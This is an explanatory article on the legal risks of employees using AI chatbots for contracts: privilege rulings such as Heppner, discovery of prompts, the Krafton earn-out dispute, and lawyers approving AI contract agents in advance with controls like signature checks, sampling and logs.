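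A company can withhold relevant chats if a legal protection covers them. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court applied it to answers that employees below senior management gave the company's lawyers so that the company could get legal advice. The privilege belongs to the company and doesn't cover the underlying facts. Some states apply it to fewer employees, and in the European Commission's competition investigations it doesn't cover a company's communications with its in-house lawyers.

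The work-product doctrine separately protects material that someone prepares because of a current or expected lawsuit. This protection is weaker because an opponent can sometimes overcome it by showing a substantial need for the material.

#### *United States v. Heppner*

Judge Jed Rakoff (2026), in *United States v. Heppner*, rejected both protections for about 31 documents recording a defendant's exchanges with Claude. Prosecutors accused Bradley Heppner, a company executive, of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. He already had lawyers and knew he was the target of the investigation when he used Claude to prepare reports on possible defences. His lawyers had not suggested this, but he later shared the reports with them. Federal agents seized the documents when they searched his home.

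Claude isn't a lawyer, and Rakoff held that this alone defeated the privilege claim. He also found that the chats weren't confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy let it train models on users' inputs and disclose data to third parties, including government authorities. Heppner's purpose was a closer question. His lawyers said he had used Claude in order to talk to them, but Rakoff asked whether he had sought legal advice from Claude itself, which disclaims giving any. The documents didn't become privileged when Heppner later sent them to his lawyers.

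The work-product claim failed because Heppner had acted on his own and the documents didn't reflect his lawyers' strategy when he created them.

The decision comes from a trial court, so it doesn't bind other judges. It concerned one person's use of a publicly available tool during a criminal investigation, not a company's use of a system with negotiated confidentiality terms. But the point that Claude isn't a lawyer applies equally to a sales director who asks a chatbot about an indemnity.

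#### Rulings that protected AI chats

Other courts have protected AI material in 2026. *Gen-AI Functions as an Interlocutor* (Langan, Herrera and Nugent, 2026) discusses the federal cases below, and *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs From Discovery* (Spencer Fane, 2026) covers the state cases.

| Case | Who used the AI | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| *Warner v. Gilbarco*, federal court in Michigan, February | A woman suing for employment discrimination without a lawyer | The work-product doctrine protected her ChatGPT material. She kept the protection because using the tool wasn't likely to put the material in her opponent's hands. |
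| *Morgan v. V2X*, federal court in Colorado, March | A man suing for employment discrimination without a lawyer | The doctrine protected his preparation, but he had to name the tool so that the company could check whether its confidential information was safe. |
| *Tate Group v. Legacy*, Texas Business Court, June | A principal of a company that had lawyers | A Texas rule protected his ChatGPT conversations, but the company had to disclose which case materials it had shared with ChatGPT. |
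| *Assini v. Hayward*, New York trial court, June | A defendant without a lawyer | The court blocked subpoenas for his prompts, uploads and outputs. |

The Texas ruling is the most useful to companies, because the user was neither a lawyer nor representing himself. The Texas rule expressly covers material that a party prepares for its own lawsuit, while Rakoff applied a narrower federal standard that covers material prepared by lawyers or at their request. Haynes Boone's *Work Product Protection Can Extend to a Litigant’s AI Conversations* reports that the Texas court still ordered the company to produce some pages that didn't qualify for protection.

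All four rulings protect preparation for a lawsuit, and none holds that a chatbot conversation is privileged legal advice. They would probably not help the sales director, who wrote his prompts to close a deal. The Employer Handbook's *Claude, ChatGPT, and Privilege* gives a similar example of a human resources manager who pastes performance notes and leave records into a public chatbot to improve a termination memo. The privilege doesn't apply because no lawyer is involved.

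#### Was *Heppner* right?

Bridget Mary McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, and Shlomo Klapper, who founded an AI company for courts, argue that the *Heppner* ruling treats software as if it were a person. In Langan and colleagues' summary of their argument, courts should ask whether the information was already privileged and whether using the tool waived the privilege. Lawyers' emails stay privileged even though a technology company stores them, and McCormack and Klapper see no reason to treat Claude differently.

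Langan and colleagues reply that an AI model can differ from email storage if the company trains it on users' inputs. Researchers have made models reproduce passages from their training data, so a distinctive fact in one person's prompt could in theory appear in someone else's answer, though Langan and colleagues accept that the risk may be very small. They also argue that earlier appeals court decisions left Rakoff little choice on work product.

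The critics have a good argument about confidentiality, but an employee's conversation with a chatbot still wouldn't be a conversation with a lawyer. Confidentiality matters more when an employee pastes in advice that was already privileged. In a footnote, Rakoff wrote that Heppner had waived any privilege in information from his lawyers by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic. If the sales director pastes a lawyer's email about a liability cap into a public chatbot to get a second opinion, an opponent could argue that the email is no longer privileged. The company could reply that only management, not a sales director, can waive its privilege, but it would be safer to avoid the dispute.

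### Does it help if a lawyer directed the work?

Rakoff suggested the result might have been different if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude, because Claude "might arguably" then have functioned like a professional who assists a lawyer. He cited *United States v. Kovel*, a 1961 decision that extended the privilege to an accountant who helped a law firm advise its client.

After the hospital group complains, a company lawyer might ask the contract manager to organize the repair records with the company's approved AI tool so that she can advise on the claim. She tells him which records to use and to send the result only to her. The tool's supplier has promised not to train on the data or share it. The company could then answer each of the problems in *Heppner*, because the manager is helping a lawyer, the work is confidential and its purpose is legal advice. The company could also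 claim work-product protection, since a lawsuit is likely.

This position is much stronger than the sales director's, but still uncertain. Rakoff's comment wasn't part of his decision. Haynes Boone noted that no court had yet ruled on whether a tool whose contract bars training and sharing should be treated differently. Gunderson Dettmer's *Client Insight* (2026) advises that such terms can support a claim of confidentiality but don't create a privilege. The sales director's prompts would have been more confidential in the approved tool, but he still wouldn't have been consulting a lawyer.

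A general policy telling staff to use the approved tool for legal questions is probably not enough direction either. The lawyer should ask for a particular piece of work and state the legal question it will help her answer. A general counsel who also has a business role needs to be especially clear about the legal question, because the privilege doesn't cover her commercial advice.

### Which records can the other side demand?

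In a typical American lawsuit over the hospital contract, the records would probably fall out like this if they are relevant:

| Record | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The sales director's prompts before signing | The company must produce them. |
| Drafts the two sides exchanged | The company must produce them, and the other side already has copies. |
| An internal draft with a lawyer's comments | The company can usually withhold the legal advice. |
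| The approval record | The company must usually disclose who approved the contract and when, but may be able to withhold the legal reasons. |
| A lawyer's own prompts while preparing for the lawsuit | The company can usually withhold them as work product. |
| An employee's prompts for the lawsuit, without a lawyer's direction | The result depends on the court, as *Heppner* and the Texas case show. |
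| Prompts that shaped the opinion of an expert who will testify | The company may have to produce them. |

*Concord Music Group v. Anthropic*, a 2025 case in California, gives some support to the point about lawyers' prompts. Dechert cites the case as authority that prompts and AI settings can be attorney work product.

Experts are different because the other side must be able to test how they reached their opinions. In *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil*, a magistrate judge ordered a party to produce the prompts its expert had used to narrow the documents for her report, although nobody had kept a complete record of the prompts. Spencer Fane noted in July that the order was on hold. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reports that a district judge later ruled that such prompts are part of the basis for an expert's opinions.

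Some AI suppliers offer zero data retention, which means they don't store prompts and outputs. This reduces the risk of a leak, but it can also leave a company that uses the AI unable to explain what happened. *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026) describes a U.S. Justice Department memo of December 3. The memo directs prosecutors to consider whether a company's records reliably show the instructions, decisions and warnings around its use of AI, and what the system did. It mentions zero data retention, among other arrangements. The memo creates no new legal duty to keep records, but a company under investigation would be better off with a good reason for not having them.

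### *Krafton*: a chatbot's plan becomes evidence

In 2021, the South Korean game publisher Krafton bought Unknown Worlds, the studio that makes the Subnautica games. It paid $500 million and promised an earn-out, a later payment that depended on the studio's revenue. Krafton would owe $3.12 for every dollar of revenue above $69.8 million, with the payment capped at $250 million, which it would reach at about $150 million of revenue. The contract left the studio's two founders and its chief executive, Ted Gill, in operational control, and Krafton could dismiss them only for cause.

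By May 2025, Krafton expected to owe a $191.8 million earn-out after the release of Subnautica 2, about twice its estimate of the studio's value to the company. Its chief executive, Changhan Kim, began to consider dismissing the studio's leaders. On June 2, Maria Park, Krafton's head of corporate development, warned him that dismissing them for cause probably wouldn't end the earn-out and could lead to a lawsuit. Kim then asked ChatGPT, which answered that the earn-out would be "difficult to cancel".

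Kim kept asking ChatGPT and, at its suggestion, formed a task force to negotiate a deal on the earn-out or take over the studio. ChatGPT also produced a strategy in case there was no deal, which included locking down the studio's publishing rights on Steam (an online game store) and preparing materials for a legal defence. Krafton followed most of these recommendations over the next month, and on July 1 it sent the three leaders termination letters.

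Vice Chancellor Will found in *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc.* (2026) that Krafton had breached the contract by dismissing them without cause and taking control of the studio. She rejected Krafton's later explanations as pretexts. She reinstated Gill with control over the game's release and extended the earn-out period by 258 days, the length of his absence. She left damages for a later phase of the case.

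The ChatGPT chats mattered because they helped show why Krafton acted. Using ChatGPT wasn't the breach, and Krafton would presumably have lost if a consultant had written the same plan. Kim admitted at trial that he had deleted relevant ChatGPT logs, including the one from June 2. Deleting them didn't hide the June 2 answer or the later strategy, because he had described the answer in a message to Park and shared the strategy with another executive. Sidley's *Earnouts, AI, and Equitable Remedies* concludes that executives' own use of AI may not be privileged if it doesn't involve legal advice from counsel.

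*Krafton* isn't a clear case of bypassing the legal department, because Kim had brought it in by the end of May and it wrote a letter of demands to the founders. Park, who gave the warning on June 2, was a business executive. The case also shows a problem that verification can't solve. ChatGPT's first answer about the earn-out matched Park's warning. Kim needed someone with the authority to stop him, because ChatGPT would still write the plan he asked for next, even after giving him an unwelcome answer.

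### Is the employee practising law without a licence?

Every state restricts the practice of law, mostly to licensed lawyers, but states define it differently. The restrictions mainly protect people who might rely on an unqualified person for legal help. An employee who drafts his employer's own contract is generally doing the company's business, since a company can act only through people. The sales director therefore probably didn't practise law, though he did break company policy.

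The risk is greater when someone who isn't a lawyer does legal work for others, for example by offering to have a chatbot write a distributor's contracts with its customers. In court, a company ordinarily needs a licensed lawyer to represent it.

A tool that answers colleagues' questions about the company's contracts is probably acceptable for a similar reason. The official comment to the American Bar Association's Model Rule 5.5 allows lawyers to instruct nonlawyers whose jobs require knowledge of the law, such as claims adjusters and bank employees. A chatbot that tells sales staff which liability caps the playbook allows gives them similar instruction. But if a technician asks it whether the company may refuse his medical leave, he is asking about his own rights, and his interests may conflict with the company's. The tool should tell him that it doesn't advise him personally and that he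 may want his own lawyer.

A disclaimer is especially useful in Texas, where the statutory definition of practising law excludes software that clearly and conspicuously states that it is no substitute for a lawyer's advice. Other states may give a disclaimer less weight. In California, lawyers who set up an internal chatbot also have to consider SB 574's ban on delegating the practice of law to generative AI. There is little case law on internal tools, so a legal department should limit its chatbot to questions its lawyers have already answered.

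### How can the company repair the damage?

The legal department first has to find the contract. For sales contracts, it can compare customer invoices with the contracts on file and search the company's electronic signature accounts. It can also ask employees to report unreviewed contracts by a certain date and promise not to punish those who do, because a manager who expects to lose his bonus has a reason to keep quiet until the customer sues.

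A lawyer then reviews the signed contract to determine whether it binds the company, what the company has to do next, and whether any term is illegal or conflicts with another contract. She should record the actual date of her review, because a backdated approval is false evidence, which is worse than a missing approval.

If a lawsuit is likely, she must also make sure the company preserves relevant prompts and outputs and turns off any automatic deletion. Katten advises naming AI tools, including consumer ones, in the written notice that tells employees what to keep. Her interviews with employees may be privileged under *Upjohn*, but interviewing the sales director doesn't make his earlier chats privileged.

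She has to work quickly because the company can accept an unauthorized contract without meaning to. Under the Restatement, a company can ratify an earlier act expressly or by its conduct, which gives the act the same effect as if the company had authorized it. If the vice-president learns the hospital contract's terms and keeps the group's first payment of $150,000, the company has probably ratified the contract. It must accept or reject the whole contract, so it can't keep the money and refuse the four-hour repairs.

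A company usually isn't bound by its ratification of a contract if it didn't know the important facts. It may still be bound if it knew that it hadn't read the contract and ratified it anyway. The vice-president therefore shouldn't write "we'll honour whatever he signed" before the lawyer has reviewed the contract.

If the director had apparent authority, the contract already binds the company, so the company loses little by ratifying it. An amendment would probably be more useful. The company could offer to keep spare parts at each hospital if the group agrees to cap the credits at $15,000 a year. The group is more likely to agree before the first late repair than after it is owed $50,000.

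Whether the manufacturer can end the contract early depends on the terms the chatbot wrote. If they let it leave on 90 days' notice, the lawyer can limit the loss. If there is no such clause, the manufacturer may have to perform for three years or negotiate a way out. It could refuse to perform on the ground that the director's signature never bound it, but if a court later finds that he had apparent authority, that refusal is a breach.

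The lawyer should also check the company's insurance before she offers the hospital group any money. Some policies cover only claims that the company reports during the policy period, and some let it report a problem before anyone makes a claim. Many policies exclude liability that the company took on by contract, so the insurer may refuse to pay the credits but still defend other claims in the same lawsuit. Policies also often forbid the company from admitting fault or settling without the insurer's consent. The company could lose its cover if the sales director sends an email that apologizes and promises to "make this right".

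## Can a lawyer approve AI work in advance?

Under advance approval, a lawyer approves a template, a playbook or a set of limits, and business staff or an AI agent then issue contracts within them without a lawyer reading each one first. When employees can issue routine contracts without waiting for a lawyer, the company has fewer unauthorized contracts to fix.

Long before AI, a lawyer could approve the terms printed on an order form once, and sales clerks could then use the form thousands of times. The customer could either sign the form or send it back with changes for a person to read. An AI agent can respond to those changes itself and write new wording, so the lawyer has to decide much more carefully what she is approving.

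### What the lawyer has to fix beforehand

An instruction such as "low-risk confidentiality agreements don't need review" leaves each employee to decide what is low-risk. The oven manufacturer's lawyer could instead write down these limits for its standard confidentiality agreement, in which two companies promise to keep each other's information secret:

| Item | What the lawyer approves |
|---|---|
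| Document type | The company's two-way confidentiality agreement, version 7, for early business talks |
| Counterparty | Companies based in the United States that aren't on the lists of competitors, sanctioned parties or current disputes |
| Value | No payment under the agreement, and talks about a deal worth up to $1 million |
| Permitted edits | Names, addresses, the purpose of the talks, and a confidentiality period of two to five years |
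| Stop conditions | Any other change to the text; any exchange of personal data; more than 20 releases in a day |
| Tool | The AI tool and settings that the department tested, by version |
| Expiry date | March 31, 2027, or earlier if the template or the tool changes |
| Responsible lawyer | A commercial lawyer, by name, with a named deputy |

A lawyer who approves AI work in advance lists the edits she permits, and the system releases no others. If she listed forbidden edits instead, the system would release any change she hadn't thought of. The approval also has an expiry date, so someone has to review the limits again even if nobody has complained about them.

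Advance approval covers only the legal decision, so the company still needs business approval and a signature.

### One agreement, three outcomes

The manufacturer's purchasing manager wants to talk to an Ohio company about glass for oven doors. The Ohio company asks for three years of confidentiality instead of two. The AI tool enters the new period, and a separate program compares the result with version 7 word by word. The only differences are ones the lawyer has permitted, so the system sends the agreement for signature within minutes.

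A Michigan company with a German parent returns the same agreement with one word changed, so that German law governs it instead of Delaware law. The AI tool rates the change as minor, but the comparison program stops the agreement because governing law isn't on the list of permitted edits.

The lawyer sees that the change could cause problems because the agreement still sends disputes to the Delaware courts, which would have to determine what German law provides, probably with the help of paid experts. If the sensor company leaked a design, the manufacturer would want an urgent court order, and an argument about foreign law could delay it. She offers New York law, the sensor company accepts, and she approves that version individually. If other suppliers ask for New York law, she can add it to the permitted edits.

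The system also releases an agreement it should have stopped. An engineer wants to show a Pennsylvania factory how the manufacturer coats the inside of its ovens so that grease doesn't stick. He gives the agreement's purpose as "possible manufacturing cooperation". The factory isn't on any of the lists, the text matches version 7, and the confidentiality period is two years.

The coating process is a trade secret, which the law protects only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. When the factory's promise of secrecy ends two years later, the factory may be free to use the process. A court could also find that the manufacturer gave up its protection by revealing the process under a promise that would expire. A lawyer who had known about the plan would have required secrecy for as long as the process remained a trade secret.

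The lawyer had approved every word of that agreement, but for use in ordinary business talks. Nothing in the text or on the form showed what the engineer was going to reveal. The lawyer can add a question about secret designs and processes, which will help if the next engineer answers it correctly, but she can't write a question for every unusual fact.

### Where companies already do this

Walmart's supplier negotiations are a large and fairly well documented example. Walmart has more than 100,000 suppliers, and about 20% of them had signed standard terms, often without negotiation. In January 2021, its Canadian business began a three-month trial of a negotiating chatbot from the software company Pactum. *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (Harvard Business Review, 2022) describes the trial, but it isn't an independent assessment because one of its authors led the project at Walmart.

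Walmart's buyers chose the suppliers and helped write the negotiating scenarios. Its legal team made sure the chatbot's script and the resulting contract met company standards. So lawyers probably approved the form of contract, though they may also have read individual contracts during the trial.

Walmart decided beforehand what it would trade. In return for discounts or more time to pay, it could give up its right to end a contract immediately without a reason and offer 30, 60 or 90 days' notice instead. The article gives five examples of longer payment periods, which combine with four termination arrangements (immediate or one of the three notice periods) to make 20 possible deals. A lawyer could read all of them before the chatbot offered any.

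Walmart invited about 100 suppliers, and 89 took part. The chatbot reached agreement with 64% of them, against a target of 20%, and the average negotiation took 11 days. Walmart saved an average of 1.5% and extended its payment terms to an average of 35 days. After Walmart improved the scripts and expanded to the United States, Chile and South Africa, the chatbot closed deals with 68% of the suppliers it approached, and Walmart saved 3%.

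The programme kept growing. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation*, Walmart International has automated negotiations over more than $7 billion of spending and gained at least 5% more value than with traditional negotiations. In July, Procurement Magazine (2026) still described Walmart as using Pactum at scale. Pactum claims more than 50 large customers, including Honeywell, with over 2,500 autonomous negotiations.

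These are commercial results, and none of them shows how often a contract contained a legal mistake. The savings also don't appear to account for what Walmart could lose if it had to give 90 days' notice to end a contract it wanted to leave at once. Because the original chatbot led suppliers through structured scripts, its success is weak evidence about an agent that writes its own clauses.

*How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, from the MIT Center for Transportation & Logistics, gives two examples of systems that act on their own within limits. Walmart uses AI to negotiate restocking terms for frequently bought, low-margin goods without human approval. The chip maker AMD uses a tool from Luminance to mark up confidentiality agreements, though that doesn't necessarily mean the tool signs them.

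Legal departments can also buy self-service tools for business staff. Legal AI Toolbox's *Streamline In-House Legal Teams with Wordsmith Legal* describes one that rates contracts as low, medium or high risk based on features such as value, liability caps and indemnities. Lawyers set the rules, and a salesperson can complete a confidentiality agreement that meets them. The page reads like marketing and gives no error rates, so a legal department would need to run its own test.

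#### Garfield.Law and LawFairy

In spring 2025, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) authorized Garfield.Law as the first purely AI-based law firm in England and Wales. The firm helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims courts. It describes its own process more cautiously than do the many people who cite it as proof that AI can do legal work without a lawyer's review.

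The SRA requires named solicitors to answer for everything Garfield's system produces. Garfield takes a step only if the client has approved it. The system can't propose case law, a restriction meant to limit hallucinations. The firm also planned to oversee claims more closely during its launch phase.

Philip Young, Garfield's co-founder, described a further check in *UK's SRA takes unprecedented approach in authorising AI-enabled law firms* (Thomas, 2026). He said that before the firm issues any document that a large language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) has helped to create, a lawyer checks it. A separate system of fixed rules has overall control. In April 2026, then, Garfield was reviewing these documents individually rather than approving them in advance.

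A month later, the firm won its first trial. Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence-based law firm wins in court* reports that a freelancer recovered £7,000 for about £400 in Garfield's fees, and that the AI did all the legal work before the trial. A barrister then argued the case. Legal Cheek's *AI law firm wins court case in UK first* (2026) also reports that no lawyer handled the pre-trial work. These accounts are consistent with Young's only if a lawyer's check doesn't count as "handling" the work, or if the language model played no part in the documents.

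By June 2026, Garfield said it had processed more than 600 claims and recovered about £500,000. It didn't publish how many documents its lawyers corrected. Young says corrections are now comparatively rare and that the human check might soon be "more a risk factor than a benefit". He has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and rare corrections can also mean the lawyers are checking carelessly.

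LawFairy, which the SRA authorized in February 2026, is closer to advance approval. It applies encoded immigration rules to questions such as whether someone qualifies for a visa, and it flags cases that require judgment so that a person can assess them. Sönke Lund, who chairs an International Bar Association working group on AI, warns that such a system may not detect when a case falls under an exception that its rules don't include. The manufacturer's system made the same kind of mistake with the coating process.

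### Software can form a contract that nobody reads

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act lets computer programs form contracts. It is a model law that every American state except New York has adopted in some form. Section 14 covers "electronic agents", which are programs that can act or respond without a person reviewing each action. The Minnesota Legislature's *Automated Transactions* contains that state's version of the section.

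The first part of the section lets two companies' programs form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" the programs' actions or the resulting terms. For example, a restaurant chain's stock program could order 500 door seals from the manufacturer's sales program at two in the morning. The second part covers contracts between a program and a person, such as a purchasing chatbot and a supplier's employee who negotiates with it. Under the third part, ordinary contract law determines the terms. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Automated transactions; contracts* has the same wording on how the contract is formed.

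Under Section 14, a contract can be formed without a person's involvement, but there must still be an offer and an acceptance. The parties must also have agreed to deal electronically, which a court can infer from their conduct. The model law dates from 1999, when most automated contracting programs followed fixed rules. Courts still have to settle questions about AI agents that depart from their instructions.

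A company would be unwise to count on that uncertainty. Material Handling & Logistics' *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* advises that the company, not the software, is responsible for the software's mistakes. If the manufacturer keeps performing the contracts its agent negotiates, suppliers can reasonably rely on the agent's acceptances, much as the hospital group relied on the sales director's signature.

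When people negotiate, the employee who receives the draft, the manager who approves it or the vice-president who signs it may notice a bad term. If an AI agent accepts the term, it may go unnoticed until the first dispute. Limits on what the agent can accept therefore have to apply before its message leaves the company. An instruction in the agent's prompt is too weak, because the agent may misread it. A separate program should block any acceptance outside the approved terms.

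A contract also doesn't always need a formal signature. An agent could bind the manufacturer by emailing "we accept your revised terms." The manufacturer can reduce this risk by stating in every negotiation that it isn't bound until a named officer signs, as long as it also acts accordingly.

### Has the lawyer made a decision?

Supporters of advance approval argue that it lets lawyers spend their time on contracts that need their judgment. In the earlier queue example, the lawyer receives 9.5 contracts a day. Removing two routine ones a day would cut her average turnaround from two days to 0.4. The real gain would be smaller, because the remaining contracts would take longer to review than the routine ones.

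Supporters of advance approval also point out that without it, contracts often get no careful individual review. A promotional interview in Procurement Magazine (2026) accepts that major contracts need people but argues that most suppliers get no negotiation because purchasing teams lack the capacity. Legal departments in many companies likewise lack the capacity to review every contract. An approved template is safer than a chatbot's draft that has had no legal approval.

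A quick answer removes one reason to bypass the lawyer, but it doesn't help with a sales director who wants a term the lawyer has refused. It can also tempt employees to describe their deals to fit the limits, for example by calling a technical disclosure "early talks".

Opponents reply that a lawyer who never sees a document has made no decision about it. Lund asks whether existing complaints systems can handle disputes in which no individual lawyer exercised judgment. Solicitors Journal's *Why Agentic AI makes human judgment more important* adds that a review tool can find conflicts between the documents it is given, but a person has to ask whether there are other documents.

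How far the opponents are right depends on what the lawyer could read when she gave her approval. For the door glass agreement, she had read all the legal wording and considered each permitted confidentiality period. She decided that the text was fit for ordinary talks with an American company, and that decision can cover the hundredth company as well as the first. If an agent writes its own indemnity under a playbook, the wording didn't exist when she approved the playbook, so only the agent has decided that it fits her rules.

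Under the American professional rules, a lawyer who regularly checks the work of a contract manager filling in an approved template would ordinarily satisfy Rule 5.3. But letting an agent send new clauses that nobody has read is hard to reconcile with Alabama's advice to have a human checkpoint and California's guidance on reviewing all outputs. The State Bar of California warns that agents increase the risk of lawyers relying on automated processes "without contemporaneous review".

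Lawyers can probably also comply more easily with California's ban on delegating the practice of law to generative AI if a simple comparison program makes the release decision, because such a program only checks for forbidden differences and doesn't generate anything. No court has tested this argument.

#### The English approach to delegation

Supporters can now draw a comparison with English law. The case summary for the Court of Appeal's *CILEX and others v. Mazur and others* (2026) explains that people who aren't licensed to conduct litigation may carry out litigation tasks on behalf of a lawyer who is, if the lawyer properly supervises them and remains responsible. The lawyer must approve some tasks beforehand, but for routine work, holding regular meetings and checking a sample may be enough. The court later clarified that inadequate supervision isn't in itself a crime, according to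 Legal Futures' *CA clarifies Mazur ruling after Law Society application* (2026).

Legal Futures' *SRA rewrites supervision guidance after Mazur ruling* reports that solicitors can delegate through defined processes as well as individual instructions. Delegating through a process comes close to approving work in advance. The process must send unusual issues to someone more senior, and solicitors should record why they designed it as they did.

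But the court was considering people who help with lawsuits, and its reasoning doesn't automatically apply to AI or to contracts. A paralegal who hears that the engineer plans to reveal the coating process might stop and ask a lawyer, even if her written instructions don't mention trade secrets. Software may not have that information, or may have no instruction to act on it. The SRA accepts that firms may use AI to support supervision, but an authorized person must remain accountable. In August 2026 it then published a warning notice, *Misuse of AI*. According to Today's Conveyancer, the regulator received 42 reports of possible AI misuse in the year to July, and some of the resulting investigations concern supervision.

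A lawyer can therefore approve a fixed text in advance for a defined kind of deal, but someone still has to notice when a deal doesn't fit. The company's records should show when an agreement was released this way. The engineer's agreement, for example, should be recorded as "released under advance approval 12", because "approved by legal" would suggest that a lawyer had considered his plan.

### Controls that make the limits hold

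#### Signature

The company can set up its electronic signature system to refuse any document without an approval number. The system should also check the document's digital fingerprint, a short code that is computed from the file and changes if anyone alters a character. This check prevents an employee from getting approval for one version and sending another.

The check works only on documents that go through the company's system. An employee can sign on paper, click "accept" on a website or use a signing link from the other party, as the warehouse manager did with the forklift lease. A strict system may encourage employees to bypass it. If it rejects a contract over a corrected typo ten minutes before a deadline, the salesperson may ask the customer to send a signing link instead. The department needs a quick way to approve small corrections, and it should tell regular customers and suppliers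 which signing system the company uses.

#### Payment

The accounts department can refuse to pay an invoice that has no approved contract number. This catches many contracts that employees signed outside the approval process, but only after the contract is made. If the contract binds the company, refusing to pay may be a breach. The department should therefore send the invoice to a lawyer, with a deadline, instead of leaving the supplier unpaid.

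Employees can avoid the check by paying with a company card or by charging a new purchase to an old contract number. The accounts department can look for purchases charged to old contract numbers by comparing each invoice with what the contract covers. The payment check also misses most confidentiality agreements, which involve no payment, and sales contracts, under which the company receives money.

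#### Sampling after release

A lawyer should regularly read some of the agreements that the system released. The SRA's *Effective supervision* guidance allows a small sample for standardized, low-risk work, but the sample must include work that the supervised person didn't ask the supervisor to look at. If business staff choose the sample, they can leave out the deals they are worried about.

Reading the agreements isn't enough, because the engineer's agreement would look perfect. The SRA expects supervision to always include some direct discussion. When software has released an agreement, the lawyer can call the employee who requested it and ask what information he shared. A two-minute call to the engineer could have revealed the coating process, though possibly too late.

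The faster the software works, the more often a lawyer needs to sample its output. The SRA gives the example of a solicitor with his own cases who reviewed the work of ten paralegals only every few months, which it wouldn't regard as effective. An agent can do far more damage in that time. Walmart's chatbot could run 2,000 negotiations at once, so one wrong setting could affect all of them before anyone read the first contract. The manufacturer's limit of 20 releases a day gives its lawyer a chance to find a mistake before it affects many contracts. Business staff may respond by saving up requests or using an old copy of the template, so she should raise the limit once the samples justify it.

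#### Activity logs

A log should record the request, the tool's version, the rules it applied, every change to the text, and the release. It may be the only evidence of what an agent did. The company can lose that evidence if its vendor changes how it handles logs. Solicitors Journal notes that a vendor may shorten the time it keeps logs, record fewer actions or move detailed logs to a more expensive subscription. The journal recommends contract terms that forbid material reductions in logging, require notice of significant changes or let the customer leave. The company can also copy the logs to its own storage every day.

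Employees can keep work out of the log by drafting in a private chatbot and pasting only the final text into the approved tool. They have more reason to do this if managers use the log to criticize them individually. The log may therefore be more complete if access is restricted and the department uses it mainly to find errors.

#### Withdrawal after a change

An approval based on tests of one version of a tool shouldn't automatically carry over to the next. The State Bar of California advises lawyers to reassess a system when they use it for new legal tasks, so success with confidentiality agreements doesn't justify letting the same agent handle leases. The department can keep a set of old agreements with known answers, including the one with the German governing-law clause, and retest the tool on them after each change. It should suspend the approval after a change until the results are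 satisfactory.

Vendors don't always announce changes, and an administrator inside the company may also make a change by switching on a new AI feature. The company can restrict who is allowed to switch on new features.

A suspension can also push employees back to public chatbots if they have no other quick way to get an agreement. The manufacturer could keep the fixed version 7 available without the AI tool, so that staff can fill in the names themselves and send any other changes to a lawyer.

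Withdrawing the lawyer's approval inside the company doesn't withdraw offers that the agent has already sent, and a supplier who doesn't know about the suspension may still be able to accept one. If negotiations take 11 days on average, as they did in Walmart's trial, many offers could be open when she stops the agent. She needs a list of them from the log so that the company can withdraw the unsafe ones in writing before the suppliers accept.
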